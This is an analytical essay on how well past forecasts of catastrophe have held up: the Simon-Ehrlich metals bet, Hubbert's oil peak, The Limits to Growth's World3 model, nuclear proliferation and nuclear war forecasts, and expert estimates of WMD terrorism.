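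Those 99 bets overlap, so they are weaker evidence than 99 independent bets would be. A bet from 1997 to 2007 shares nine of its ten years with one from 1998 to 2008, so a single boom in metal prices can produce a run of wins for Ehrlich. The data include only about ten separate decades. An earlier study that Kiel and colleagues cite looked at decades that did not overlap and found that Simon would have won five out of ten, as well as a bet on the whole twentieth century. Kiel and colleagues' figures also end in 2008, after several years of rapidly rising prices. Marginal Revolution's *Revisiting Simon-Ehrlich* (2010) reproduces a count by start year that shows the same clustering. Simon won eight of the ten bets that began in the 1980s, but only four of the ten that began in the 1990s.

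One ten-year bet is therefore weak evidence about scarcity. Suppose metal prices would rise in six decades out of ten if Ehrlich's general view were right, and in four out of ten if Simon's were. Simon would then be 1.5 times as likely to win if his own view were right as if Ehrlich's were, so his win should raise an undecided person's confidence in his view only from 50% to 60%. The result is stronger evidence against confident predictions of shortages in the 1980s, particularly since Ehrlich's side chose both the metals and the date.

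Prices also move for reasons unrelated to what is in the ground. Kiel and colleagues list recessions, cartels, speculation and political upheaval among them. The price of tin, for example, collapsed in 1985 when an international cartel ran out of money to support it. Lawn (2010), in *On the Ehrlich-Simon bet*, raises the more basic objection that prices reflect how scarce one resource is relative to others, not how much of it is left. With better machinery, a mine can sell copper more cheaply each year while emptying its deposit. Prices are therefore a poor measure of the remaining stock, but Simon's claim was about how hard it would be for people to get the metals they wanted, and prices come much closer to measuring that.

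Simon and Ehrlich never agreed on a second bet. In 1995 Simon turned down an offer from Ehrlich and the climatologist Stephen Schneider, as *Care to Wager Again?* recounts. Ehrlich and Schneider wanted to bet on environmental trends such as global temperature, while Simon wanted to bet on direct measures of human welfare. The metals wager could not have settled that disagreement.

### Hubbert's curve

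In *Nuclear Energy and the Fossil Fuels* (1956), the Shell geologist M. King Hubbert tried to predict when oil production would start to fall, which happens long before the oil runs out. American output had grown by 7.9% a year from 1880 to 1930, doubling every 8.7 years. Ten more doublings would have multiplied it by about a thousand, so the growth had to end. Hubbert reasoned that the output of any finite resource starts at zero and must eventually return to zero. On a plot of output against time, the area under the curve is the total amount ever extracted, so anyone who knows that total can sketch the rest of the curve.

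Hubbert estimated that the United States would produce 150 billion barrels of oil in total, which implied that production would peak in about 1965. Adding another 50 billion barrels, eight times the oil in the giant East Texas field, would delay the peak only to about 1970.

Hubbert drew the 1956 curves by hand, as Deming (2023), in *M. King Hubbert and the rise and fall of peak oil theory*, points out. He later adopted a formula known as the logistic. If *Q* is the oil produced so far, *U* the recoverable total and *k* the initial growth rate, annual output is

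*P* = *kQ*(1 − *Q*/*U*).

While *Q* is small compared with *U*, output is close to *kQ* and grows exponentially. As the oil is used up, the term in brackets shrinks and slows growth. Output peaks at a rate of *kU*/4 when half the total is gone, then declines as a mirror image of its rise. If producers have already extracted *Q*₀, the peak is ln(*U*/*Q*₀ − 1)/*k* years away.

Wikipedia's *Hubbert peak theory* describes Hubbert's two cases as logistic curves with *k* equal to 6%. By the end of 1955 the United States had produced about 53 billion barrels. The table below applies the formula to those figures and to two higher totals associated with the USGS, both given in Resilience's *Our Petroleum Predicament*. The last two columns are calculations from the formula, not the geologists' forecasts.

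| Recoverable US total (billion barrels) | Estimate | Year of peak | Peak output (billion barrels a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | Hubbert, 1956 | 1966 | 2.3 |
| 200 | Hubbert's higher case, 1956 | 1973 | 3.0 |
| 590 | Zapp, cited in 1962 | 1995 | 8.9 |
| 1,000 | McKelvey's upper figure, 1962 | 2004 | 15.0 |

The date depends heavily on the total, *U*, which is hard to estimate from early production records because output at that stage looks much the same whatever *U* is. The forecast's accuracy therefore depended on the geologists' estimate of how much oil people would be able to recover.

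American oil output peaked in 1970 at 3.5 billion barrels and had fallen to 1.8 billion by 2008. For almost four decades Hubbert's forecasts looked far better than those of his rivals at the USGS, and they were far better on the timing of the peak. He was partly lucky. The forecast that matched 1970 was his higher case, which he thought less likely, and AAPG Explorer calls the extra 50 billion barrels in it an arbitrary addition. Cheap oil from the Middle East also gave American companies less reason to develop expensive fields at home, so geology alone did not determine the peak.

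### Shale and the moving total

American oil output began to recover in 2009. Drillers had learned to drill sideways through layers of shale, a rock too dense for oil to flow through easily, and to crack it with water and sand under high pressure. According to Deming, production passed the 1970 peak in 2018 and reached 4.5 billion barrels in 2019, more than six times the figure on Hubbert's higher curve for that year. By 2021 the United States had produced 239 billion barrels in all, 39 billion more than the larger of his two totals, and it was still pumping at close to a record rate.

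Hubbert's curve depended on how much American oil people could profitably recover. That amount had changed, although the amount in the ground had not. His paper treats fossil fuels as "an initially fixed supply", but it defines the estimates as oil "producible by methods now in use", so he was using a number that depended on technology as if geology had fixed it.

Hubbert's own sources should have made him more cautious. The geologist Lewis Weeks had estimated the recoverable oil under American land at 110 billion barrels, based on the methods of about 1948. Eight years later Hubbert raised that to 130 billion, partly because recovery methods had improved. For the Middle East he replaced Weeks's 155 billion barrels with 375 billion. He expected recovery methods to keep improving, but thought this would only slow the decline after the peak.

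Hubbert also printed the production curve for Illinois, which has two peaks. Within about five years of 1905, prospectors found most of the oil they could detect from surface rocks, and output then declined for decades. In 1937 they began to search with seismographs, which use vibrations to map buried rock, and by 1940 the state had a second peak about four times as high as the first. A single curve fitted to Illinois in 1930 would have missed most of its oil. Hubbert understood why production had peaked twice and predicted a third cycle there, yet he drew only one peak for the whole country. Ohio was his example of a single rise and decline, but its output exceeded the 1890s peak in 2019.

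Deming also argues that Hubbert's politics distorted his science. In the 1930s Hubbert helped lead the technocracy movement, which wanted engineers rather than markets to run the economy. That may explain why he paid so little attention to prices, but the forecast would have failed in the same way whatever his politics. Deming presents the negative oil price of April 2020 as a symbolic blow to the theory, but like the result of one metals bet, it is poor evidence because it depended on short-term conditions. The pandemic had cut demand so sharply that traders ran out of storage, and by the spring of 2022 oil cost more than $100 a barrel.

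Forecasts of world oil production had the same problem. Hubbert assumed a total of 1,250 billion barrels and expected a peak around 2000, but the world has already produced more than that total. In 1998, when the American decline still seemed to confirm his method, the geologists Colin Campbell and Jean Laherrère fitted a single curve to world production and predicted a peak soon after 2000, followed by an irreversible decline. Output instead rose from about 75 million barrels a day in 2000 to more than 95 million in 2023. In 2005 the oil analyst Matt Simmons, who also expected a decline, bet the journalist John Tierney that oil would average $200 a barrel in 2010. Knowledge Problem's *Julian Simon and John Tierney Were Just Lucky, He Guesses* reports that Simmons lost by a wide margin.

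Defenders of the theory reply that production of conventional crude oil, the kind that flows readily into an ordinary well, has hardly grown since the mid-2000s, and that shale and tar sands supplied most of the increase in total output. This is a fair point about geology, and future oil may cost more to extract as a result. But the warnings were about a shortage of fuel, and refineries can make petrol from shale oil too.

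## Was The Limits to Growth wrong?

*The Limits to Growth* used a computer model called World3 to study food, minerals, industry and pollution together. The book has sold ten million copies, according to American Scientist's *Computation and the Human Predicament*. Its main forecast, that growth will end during the twenty-first century unless the system changes, is still open. It did not predict a collapse before 2000, although people often cite it as the classic failed prophecy of doom. The best objection to it concerns how the model treats technology.

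*Limits to Growth Revisited* (Hecox, 1976) traces the model to a June 1970 meeting of the Club of Rome, a group of 75 people from 25 countries who worried about the state of the world. At the meeting, Jay Forrester of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) explained system dynamics, his method of simulating businesses and cities on a computer. Within weeks he had sketched a model of the world, which he developed into World2. The Volkswagen Foundation then paid $250,000 for a larger study. A team of seventeen led by Forrester's colleague Dennis Meadows expanded World2 into World3, and Donella Meadows drafted the book.

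### How World3 produces a collapse

World3 has five linked parts: population, capital, agriculture, non-renewable resources and pollution. It treats the world as a single unit and calculates how each part changes from 1900 to 2100.

Two feedback loops drive growth. More people have more children, and more factories produce more goods, some of which go into building more factories. Other loops hold growth back. If there is less food per person, for example, more people die and the population falls. A food shortage also leads people to invest more in farming, which raises the harvest.

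Growth could level off smoothly if the restraining loops acted at once, but in World3 they act late. Some pollutants take up to twenty years to damage people's health, a newborn takes about fifteen years to reach childbearing age, and families may take a generation or two to want fewer children after incomes rise. If emissions of a poison grow by 4% a year and the harm appears after twenty years, emissions will have more than doubled by the time the first victims fall ill. Meadows and her colleagues compare this to driving blindfolded while a passenger gives directions, which is safe only at low speed.

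Growth overshoots its limits because of delays, and collapse follows because society has by then used up or damaged what it depends on. Turner (2008), in *A Comparison of the Limits to Growth with Thirty Years of Reality*, explains that extracting resources in World3 takes 5% of industrial capital until about half of the original stock is gone. That share then climbs steeply, reaching 60% when only a quarter of the stock is left.

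The main scenario, called the standard run, starts 1970 with about 95% of the original stock, enough for 250 years at that year's rate of use. If use grows by 4% a year, half of the stock is gone by about 2014 and three-quarters by about 2023. The share of capital needed for extraction therefore rises from 5% to 60% in about a decade. In the model, the rise is less abrupt because use slows as costs rise. Too little capital is then left to replace worn-out machines, so industry shrinks. Farms lose fertilizer and pesticides, and hospitals lose equipment. The population keeps growing for a while because so many people are young, then falls as food and health care deteriorate.

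The sustainability researcher Gaya Herrington (2022) describes "collapse" here as a sharp decline, short of extinction, that leaves later generations much worse off than earlier ones.

### The standard run and the alternatives

The standard run assumes that people's values and the workings of the world economy stay as they were from 1900 to 1970. The other runs change some of those assumptions.

| Run | Assumptions | What ends growth | Timing |
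|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | No major change | Costly resources | Industrial output peaks in the mid-2020s, population in the mid-2030s |
| Doubled resources | Twice the original stock | Pollution | A few more years of industrial growth |
| Comprehensive technology | Abundant resources, recycling, pollution cut by three-quarters, doubled crop yields, perfect birth control | Soil erosion, depletion and pollution together | Collapse late in the twenty-first century |
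| Stabilized world | Similar technology, two-child families and deliberate limits on industry | People limit it themselves | No collapse before 2100 |

The standard run's dates come from Resilience, and other readers give slightly different ones. Meadows and her colleagues left the vertical scales off their graphs and kept the time axis vague, because they cared about the shape of the curves and considered the exact timing "not meaningful".

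Doubling the resources achieves little because growth is exponential. By the same rough calculation as before, half the stock is gone by 2030 instead of 2014. Pollution control has the same problem. When the modellers cut pollution per unit of output to a quarter and also raised crop yields, industrial output soon quadrupled and total pollution returned to its original level. At 4% growth, output quadruples in about 35 years.

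### Did the book predict a collapse before 2000?

In all the runs that Turner examined, the economy keeps growing past 2000. Yet in scientific journals, newspapers, teaching materials and a 2002 United Nations Environment Programme report, he found the claim that the book predicted exhausted resources and collapse by 2000. An early version appeared in the *New York Times* in 1972, when three economists attributed to the book a statement that vital minerals would run out within forty years. Such claims usually come from the book's table of mineral reserves, which illustrated the arithmetic of growth.

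Some of the book's figures for 2000 were too high. It mentions seven billion people "expected by the year 2000", when there were about 6.1 billion. It cites a calculation that carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million that year, but it reached about 370. It also reproduces a projection, from a 1971 *Scientific American* article by Chauncey Starr, that American nuclear capacity would grow from 11,000 to more than 900,000 megawatts by 2000. Actual capacity was a little under 100,000. The modellers took the carbon dioxide and nuclear figures from other experts, and the collapse in World3 does not depend on them.

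*The Limits to Growth* made a conditional forecast with a deadline, although its defenders often say it made no predictions at all. Meadows and her colleagues did write that none of their computer outputs was a prediction, but they also wrote that, without major change in the present system, growth in population and industry "will certainly stop within the next century, at the latest". According to the executive summary of their 1992 sequel, *Beyond the Limits*, the most likely result without significant changes was a collapse "within another few decades".

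People still treat the book as a forecast while also saying it made no predictions. *The Limits to Growth and the Return of Models of Doom*, a critical essay by eoinaldo, quotes the environmental scientist Johan Rockström praising Dennis Meadows for always stressing that he made no predictions, and then warning that "we still follow a pathway to disaster".

The condition "no major change" is so loose that almost no outcome could prove the forecast wrong. If growth continues past 2072, defenders could point to falling birth rates or solar power as major changes. The Limits to Growth also assumed that people would go on choosing goods, services and family sizes as they had during a century of growth, and admitted that a society in decline would behave differently. It therefore treated each run as valid only up to the point where growth ends, yet still concluded that the world system's basic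 behaviour was growth followed by collapse. By the book's own account, the model gives better grounds for expecting a peak than for expecting the collapse that follows.

### The critics of the 1970s

Purvis recounts in *The Limits to Growth* that the economist Wilfred Beckerman called the book "a brazen, impudent piece of nonsense". The full technical report on World3 did not come out until two years after the book, so the first reviewers could not examine the equations properly. Forrester had published the simpler World2 model in detail, and some of the most specific criticism addressed that model.

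The Yale economist William Nordhaus complained in 1973 that "not a single relationship or variable is drawn from actual data or empirical studies". He also objected that World2 had no prices, so it left out the response to scarcity that Julian Simon later bet on. But in *Debate sobre el crecimiento*, a book of interviews, he says the modellers' real contribution was to put into explicit numbers what people had grasped only as an impression.

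Forrester, Low and Mass (1974), in *The debate on World dynamics*, replied that Nordhaus had judged equations in isolation and ignored the feedback between them, and that the modellers had used historical data to choose their numbers. Nordhaus's criticism about data fits some parts of World3 much better than others. Its modellers based the link between income and resource use on figures for steel and copper, and checked the link between income and family size against surveys. They had almost no global data on how pollution affects life expectancy, so they guessed a curve in which a tenfold rise in pollution had almost no effect and a hundredfold rise had a great effect. They then tried other curves and reported that the overall pattern stayed the same. But pollution ends growth in the doubled-resources run, so the guessed curve determines how that run turns out.

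In 1972, Robert Boyd tested how far World2's results depended on its pessimism about technology. He added a technology variable that improved over time and eased the limits set by food, resources and pollution. His version of the model produced no collapse. The same equations could therefore support either technological optimism or Malthusian pessimism, depending on the assumptions put into them.

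A group at the University of Sussex did something similar with World3 in *Models of Doom* (1973), which *American Scientist* calls the most carefully argued rebuttal. The MIT team had mostly modeled technological progress as a single improvement, such as a one-time cut in resource use in 1975. The Sussex group had technology improve by a small percentage each year and found that this could postpone the collapse indefinitely.

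The depletion formula used for copper shows why the difference matters. A 250-year supply lasts 60 years if use grows by 4% a year. Doubling the stock and cutting the need for new material to a quarter, as the MIT team did in one run, makes the supply eight times as large relative to use:

ln(0.04 × 250 + 1)/0.04 = ln(11)/0.04 ≈ 60 years

ln(0.04 × 2,000 + 1)/0.04 = ln(81)/0.04 ≈ 110 years.

The eightfold improvement extends the supply by only fifty years. If industrial output grows by 4% a year but the material needed per unit of output falls by 4.5% a year, annual use shrinks by about 0.5% a year. Total use over all future time then comes to 1/0.005, or 200 years' worth at the present rate, so the 250-year supply never runs out. If the material needed per unit falls by only 2% a year, use still grows by about 2% a year and the supply lasts 90 years.

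So the dispute is about whether technology can keep pace with growth, and for how long. The modellers answered that technology costs money and takes time, while their critics treated it as free and immediate. Their book gives projected costs of reducing air pollution in one American city:

| Cut in sulphur dioxide | Cut in soot and dust | Projected cost |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 22% | $50,000 |
| 42% | 66% | $7.5 million |
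| 48% | 69% | $26 million |

The last small step more than triples the cost. This is a fair reply to anyone who assumes endless free progress, but the table also assumes fixed technology, because its costs are for equipment from about 1970. In later versions of World3, the team made technology respond to problems as they arose. For copper, at least, technology and exploration have kept up so far. Known reserves grew by about 2.1% a year between 1970 and 2025, slightly faster than use. That doesn't prove they can keep up for another century.

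Critics also showed that small changes to some of World3's numbers could greatly alter a run's results. Turner later repeated those tests and still got overshoot and collapse. In the RAND paper *On Accuracy, Precision and the Real World*, Wendy Allen (1975) concluded that Forrester and Meadows had overstated their model's usefulness for making policy. That seems right, because a model can help people think about delays and feedback without being accurate enough for choosing policies.

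### Comparisons with data

Three researchers or teams have since compared World3 with what happened. Turner compared data for 1970 to 2000 with three of the original runs: standard, comprehensive technology and stabilized world. He set most of the data equal to the model's values in 1970, so he was testing changes since then.

The standard run matched the data best overall. In 2000, actual food per person was within about 5% of the run's figure, and industrial output per person was within 15%. Population also matched closely, but only because birth rates and death rates had both fallen faster than in the model, and the two errors cancelled out. Health and education were harder to judge. Of his two stand-ins for them, electricity use per person was close to the standard run, but literacy grew much more slowly. Population in the stabilized world run was about 25% below the actual figure, as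 expected, since the world had not adopted that run's policies.

Gaya Herrington, writing as Branderhorst, repeated the exercise in *Update to Limits to Growth* (2020) with data available in 2019, ten variables and the 2004 version of World3. She added the doubled-resources run and expected the standard run to fit best, but it came third of the four. Doubled resources and comprehensive technology fitted best and the stabilized world fitted worst, though all four were fairly close to the data. A journal version, *Update to limits to growth* (2021), reports that growth in welfare, food and industry halts "over the next decade or so" in the two best-fitting runs, but only the doubled-resources run ends in a collapse. Newspapers announced that she had proved the world was on the brink of collapse. In the Club of Rome's *What a 50-year-old world model tells us about a way forward today* (2022),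 she describes this as a simplistic version of her findings.

Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2024), in *Recalibration of limits to growth*, first published online in 2023, adjusted the model to fit the data. They chose 35 of its parameters and varied them one at a time, at first between 50% and 150% of the starting value. They kept whichever change reduced the total error most, then repeated the process until the error stopped falling. Their measure of error for each variable was

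√(average of (model − data)²) / average of data.

A value of 0.02 for population means the model's typical error was about 2%. For industrial output, food, pollution, resources and services, the comparison used yearly growth rates, so a value of 1 means the typical error was as large as the average growth rate.

| Variable | Data used | Error, standard run | Error, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
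| Population | Number of people | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Industrial output | Index of industrial production | 0.81 | 0.47 |
| Food per person | Calories | 1.06 | 1.11 |
| Pollution | Carbon dioxide in the air | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Non-renewable resources | Fossil fuel use | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Services per person | Education index | 0.93 | 0.62 |
| Human welfare | Human Development Index | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Ecological footprint | Footprint accounts | 0.46 | 0.34 |
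| Weighted total | | 0.33 | 0.27 |

Recalibrating the model reduced its total error by 18% but worsened the fit for food, resources and welfare. In the recalibrated run, most variables peak higher and a few years later than in the standard run, but a shortage of resources still causes a collapse that begins between 2024 and 2030.

Some of the new parameter values are hard to believe. The delay before pollution does harm rose from 20 years to 116. The time needed to develop land for cities and industry fell from ten years to about six months. The share of working-age people in the labour force rose from 75% to 102%, which is impossible. A search that only minimizes error does not rule out such values, and they suggest that the better fit comes partly from adjusting numbers until errors offset each other.

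### Why a good fit says little about collapse

These comparisons mostly cover years before the runs diverged. In World3, extraction takes 5% of capital until half the resources are gone, whether the run starts with the smaller stock or with twice as much. By the rough calculation above, half of the smaller stock is gone by about 2014. Data from 1970 to 2000 are therefore almost no help in working out which stock the world has, although in the model the size of the stock determines whether resource depletion or pollution stops growth.

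If the same observations are about equally likely under two runs, they give no reason to prefer either. Someone who in 1970 gave the standard run a 30% chance of being right and the doubled-resources run a 70% chance should have given much the same odds in 2000, since both fitted the data well. A model can also match three decades of growth just because growth continued, so a stricter test would be whether World3 predicted the data better than simply extending earlier trends.

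The data barely separate the runs. The standard run fit best in Turner's comparison, while the doubled-resources and comprehensive-technology runs fit best in Herrington's. Nebel and colleagues found that the data fell between the standard and doubled-resources runs, which had total errors of 0.33 and 0.35. When they started their search from twice the standard resource stock instead of the standard one, it arrived at a different stock and a slightly better fit. Herrington considers the close match of all four runs a sign of World3's accuracy. But if runs with such different endings all match the past, we cannot use the match to predict which ending is coming. Herrington acknowledges that a few more years of data could reverse her ranking, because the runs diverge clearly on several variables only after 2020.

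The comparisons do refute the claim that events before 2000 had already disproved the book, and they show that its modellers foresaw the broad course of growth reasonably well. They also suggest that the world has not followed the stabilized run, although Herrington found that the gaps were often still small.

### The test in this decade

Industrial output starts to fall in the 2020s in both the standard and recalibrated runs, so new data are becoming a more informative test of the model. Nebel and colleagues thought they could already see signs of the decline, because growth in industrial production had slowed, the Human Development Index had fallen after 2019, and the world death rate had risen in 2020 for the first time since 1964. But Covid-19 explains most of the timing of these changes, and Nebel and colleagues accept that World3 can't represent short shocks such as a pandemic. The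 Human Development Index has since passed its 2019 level.

In the standard run, world population doesn't peak until the mid-2030s, so its continued growth today is not evidence against the run. Resource extraction is more relevant, because resource depletion causes the decline of industry in the standard run. Copper mines now produce more than two and a half times what the world used in 1970. But one metal can't settle the question for all industry, and the window Nebel and colleagues gave for the peak runs until 2030. They also warn that the timing of the peak is unreliable, because it depends on resources and pollution, the variables they found hardest to measure.

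If industrial output per person is clearly higher in 2035 than it is now, both runs will have been wrong about the date and the size of the resource stock. The doubled-resources run would take somewhat longer to rule out, because in it industry grows for more years before pollution stops it. The deadline for the broader 1972 forecast, that growth must stop within a century unless the system changes, would still be almost four decades away.

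## How have forecasts of catastrophe from weapons and new technologies fared?

World3 does not include war or terrorism. Forecasts of famine or shortage can start from harvests and reserves, but harm from weapons depends mostly on what a few governments or small groups decide to do. Fear of such harm became common after the First World War. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, an opinion essay, describes how writers then expected increasingly powerful weapons to destroy civilization. Some foresaw the bombing of cities but overestimated how much it would achieve. Most didn't specify a weapon or a date, so nobody can check their forecasts. After 1945, forecasters made more precise claims about nuclear weapons.

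### Kennedy's warning and the official estimates

On 21 March 1963, President John F. Kennedy told reporters he was haunted by the feeling that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and fifteen or twenty by 1975. *JFK's Nuclear Proliferation Warnings* (Gard, 2012) quotes a later answer in which he raised the possible number in the 1970s to 25. The four were the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France. By 1970 China had tested a bomb and Israel had probably built one in secret, which made six. India exploded a device in 1974. Today there are nine nuclear states, including Pakistan and North Korea. South Africa built a few bombs and later dismantled them.

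According to Time's *Week of Mar. 29, 1963*, Kennedy said there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 "unless we are successful", a condition that people often leave out. He was speaking about slow negotiations with the Soviet Union over a ban on nuclear tests.

A month earlier, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara had told Kennedy in a secret memorandum that at least eight more countries might have the bomb within ten years. He expected more to follow because the cost of making a bomb would fall to between a half and a fifth of its level at the time. Moeed Yusuf's *Predicting Proliferation* (2009) reviews six decades of such forecasts by American intelligence agencies and outside experts. Few included probabilities, unlike the 25-year forecasts that the psychologist Philip Tetlock later scored. The table compares five of the nuclear forecasts with what happened.

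| Forecast | Countries named as able or likely to build a bomb | Countries that built one |
|---|---|---|
| US intelligence, 1957 | Canada, France and Sweden, within ten years | France |
| National Planning Association, 1960 | Twelve countries, within five years | France and China in time, India later |
| McNamara, 1963 | China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel, within ten years | China and Israel in time, India and South Africa later |
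| Leonard Beaton, 1966 | Eight countries, between 1975 and 1985 | Pakistan and South Africa |
| CIA, 1975 | Ten countries, no date | Pakistan and South Africa |

Beaton, a defence writer, also thought there could be 32 nuclear states by 1995, but there were eight. According to Yusuf, every country that built a bomb had earlier been named as a likely nuclear state by at least one forecaster, but most of the countries named never started a weapons programme. If every country once considered a leading suspect had built a bomb, there would have been at least 19 nuclear powers by 2009.

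Forecasters sometimes expected nuclear weapons to spread more slowly than they did. Five days before the first Soviet nuclear test in August 1949, American intelligence still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb. In 1957 it estimated that China was more than ten years from a bomb, but China tested one seven years later. In 1975 the CIA listed ten countries that it thought might build nuclear weapons, and North Korea was not among them.

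### Capacity and intent

In 1960 the British politician Denis Healey, later defence minister, wrote that no country able to make atomic weapons had yet resisted doing so. He had only a few cases, and Canada was already a counterexample. Beaton and the science writer John Maddox calculated in 1962 that Canada had been able to build a bomb since 1957, and they described the country as hostile to having one.

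The National Planning Association, an American research group, forecast which countries would build nuclear bombs largely from their capacity to do so, ranking them by measures of technology and industry. Suppose twenty countries can build a nuclear bomb, a quarter of them want one, and allies or treaties dissuade half of those. Two or three countries will then build one (20 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 2.5), but a forecaster who counts only capacity will predict twenty. The error will grow as more countries industrialize.

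Government analysts paid more attention to motives than outside experts did, and were generally less pessimistic. In 1960 they judged that Italy, Norway, the Netherlands and several others would be able to build a bomb but had no interest in one, as long as the American promise to defend them stayed credible. McNamara rated motives too, but Kennedy didn't mention those ratings to the press. Motives matter a great deal but are hard to predict ten years ahead, and the ratings turned out to be only a rough guide. Of the four countries without a bomb that McNamara rated at least "moderate", China and Israel built one, and Egypt and West Germany did not. Of the other five on his list, all rated "low" or "unclear", India and South Africa built one.

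Yusuf considers American and Soviet security guarantees one of the most important influences on how fast nuclear weapons spread. Guarantees probably did reduce the number of nuclear states. West Germany and Japan, for example, had American protection and built no bombs. But guarantees can't explain why Britain and France built bombs despite American protection, or why Sweden and Switzerland built none even though they belonged to no alliance.

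Most of the error in Kennedy's warning up to 1970 must have come from overestimating how many governments wanted the bomb, rather than from governments acting on the warning. The warning helped make the case for a test ban, but the partial ban of 1963 was a weak obstacle because it still allowed underground tests. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty only took effect in March 1970, so it can't explain why there were six nuclear powers that year instead of ten. The treaty more plausibly deserves some of the credit for the years after 1970, when it gave governments a way to check on their neighbours.

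Forecasters also expected chain reactions, in which one country's nuclear bomb would lead others to build their own. In 1977 the analysts Lewis Dunn and William Overholt outlined a chain from India through Pakistan to Iran, Saudi Arabia, Iraq and beyond. Pakistan did follow India, but the chain went no further. Another chain ran through Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, none of which has built a bomb, even after North Korea's tests.

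Pelopidas (2011), in *Oracles of Proliferation*, argues for a different explanation, that American experts and policymakers shared a "proliferation paradigm", a view of history in which they could imagine governments doing only more or less of what they had done before. Yusuf offers some support for this, since he found no forecast that questioned whether the bomb would keep spreading, and even the optimists hoped only to slow it down. The two explanations are compatible. Confusing capacity with intent made the lists too long, and a shared view of history would explain why experts kept producing long lists after the earlier ones had failed. William Ascher's term "assumption drag" describes the same habit.

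American estimates of the Soviet arsenal were also too high. In December 1957 intelligence analysts predicted that the Soviet Union would have up to 500 intercontinental missiles by mid-1961, but the actual number was four. That was a short-range forecast, but such errors had lasting effects. Yusuf concludes that exaggerated estimates encouraged arms-control talks but also helped justify a much larger American arsenal than deterrence required.

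He himself forecast in 2009 that the nuclear world of 2020 could look much like the one he knew, with no large chain reactions in Asia. He was right, though his forecast was close to a prediction of no change.

### Nuclear war

In December 1960, the British scientist and novelist C. P. Snow told the American Association for the Advancement of Science that unless the world accepted limits on nuclear arms, beginning with a test ban, some of the bombs were certain to go off within ten years. In 1979, the political scientist Hans Morgenthau said that the world was moving inescapably toward a strategic nuclear war and that he did not believe anything could prevent it.

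Snow's deadline passed without a nuclear attack. Governments had taken the first step he asked for, the partial test ban, but the arms race he feared continued, so the condition he attached to his forecast is only a weak defence of it. Morgenthau gave no date, so his forecast can't strictly fail, though it can become less credible. Both men seem to have assumed that leaders would not grow more careful as the danger grew. The American scholar Michael Mandelbaum, whom Yusuf quotes, predicted in 1983 that the superpowers would go on deterring each other and that the nuclear future would resemble the past. So far he has been right, though most experts at the time were far gloomier.

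No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but that says less about the risk than it seems to. If the chance of nuclear war had been *p* in each year since Snow's speech, the chance of 66 years without one would be (1 − *p*)⁶⁶:

*p* = 5%: 0.03  
*p* = 1%: 0.52  
*p* = 0.1%: 0.94

The years without nuclear war are strong evidence against an annual risk of 5%, and even stronger evidence against Snow's forecast that war was nearly certain. But they are only weak evidence for a risk of 0.1% a year over one of 1%, because a period this long without war is less than twice as probable at the lower risk. At 1% a year, the chance of nuclear war over a century would be 63%.

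Some people think the world has simply been lucky to avoid nuclear war. Heisbourg argues in *How Bad Would the Further Spread of Nuclear Weapons Be* that the spread of the bomb was more dangerous than the lasting taboo on its use suggests. The usual evidence for luck is near misses. In September 1983, for example, the Soviet early-warning system reported five American missiles in flight, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm.

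Near misses can be evidence for or against forecasts of war. If ten incidents each had a one-in-three chance of leading to war, the chance of avoiding war every time would be under 2%. If each had a one-in-fifty chance, it would be 82%. Surviving a long series of alarms therefore suggests that most were less dangerous than they looked. But even at one in fifty, ten incidents together carry a substantial 18% risk of war.

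How strongly each incident points to luck depends on what else could have stopped it. Petrov's superiors would still have had to decide to launch, and they might have doubted the warning too. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the officers of a Soviet submarine could fire a nuclear torpedo without further word from Moscow, and by some accounts one officer's objection kept the captain from using it. If those accounts are right, the submarine incident is much better evidence for luck than Petrov's.

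The record is also biased, because few people would be left to score the forecasts after a war that killed nearly everyone. This bias doesn't explain why Snow was wrong, because he predicted only that some bombs would go off, which need not have killed nearly everyone.

The political scientist John Mueller disagrees with those who credit luck for the absence of a third world war, and he considers nuclear weapons essentially irrelevant to it. If the superpowers had other strong reasons to avoid such a war, the true risk was lower than the alarms suggest. But the absence of war fits his explanation and a run of luck about equally well.

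### Terrorism with weapons of mass destruction

Fear of nuclear terrorism grew after the Soviet Union collapsed, and again after the attacks of 11 September 2001. *The Lugar Survey On Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar, 2005) reported experts' estimates of the risk. Richard Lugar, who chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, sent questions to 132 experts whose opinions he valued and received 85 replies. He stressed that this was not a scientific poll. The table gives the median answers, with averages in brackets. A dirty bomb spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion.

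| Event somewhere in the world | Within 5 years | Within 10 years | Outcome by 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack with a nuclear explosion | 10% (16.4%) | 20% (29.2%) | None |
| Major biological terrorist attack with numerous deaths | 10% (19.7%) | 20% (32.6%) | None |
| Major chemical terrorist attack with numerous deaths | 15% (20.1%) | 15% (30.5%) | None that clearly fits |
| Dirty bomb affecting a major part of a city | 25% (27.1%) | 40% (39.8%) | None |

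The deadliest chemical attack of that decade killed hundreds of people with sarin at Ghouta, Syria, in 2013. It doesn't count because the question was about attacks by terrorists, and Western governments blamed this one on the Syrian army.

Although none of the four attacks happened, the median answers on nuclear attack and dirty bombs earn Brier scores of 0.04 and 0.16, both better than the 0.25 for always answering "50%". Lugar estimated from the answers that the chance of at least one of the four attacks within ten years was as high as 70%. At that level of risk, a decade without an attack had a 30% chance, compared with 90% if the combined risk was only 10%. A reader who thought the two estimates equally likely should therefore be 75% confident in the lower one after ten quiet years, which is a real change but doesn't refute the higher one. The four experts who gave a nuclear attack a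 100% chance were wrong, and their answers account for about 5 of the 29.2 points in the average answer on nuclear attack.

Readers overstated these probabilities. With a year of the five-year period left, a post on Arms Control Wonk (2009) suggested that 2010 would have to be gruesome for the estimates to be valid, but a 10% or 25% estimate can be valid even if no attack occurs. Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (2024) catalogues later uses of the survey, including a story from the Bellona Foundation, an environmental group. The story's web address gives a 70% chance of "a nuclear terrorist act" in the next decade, but the survey's 70% was for an attack of any of the four kinds.

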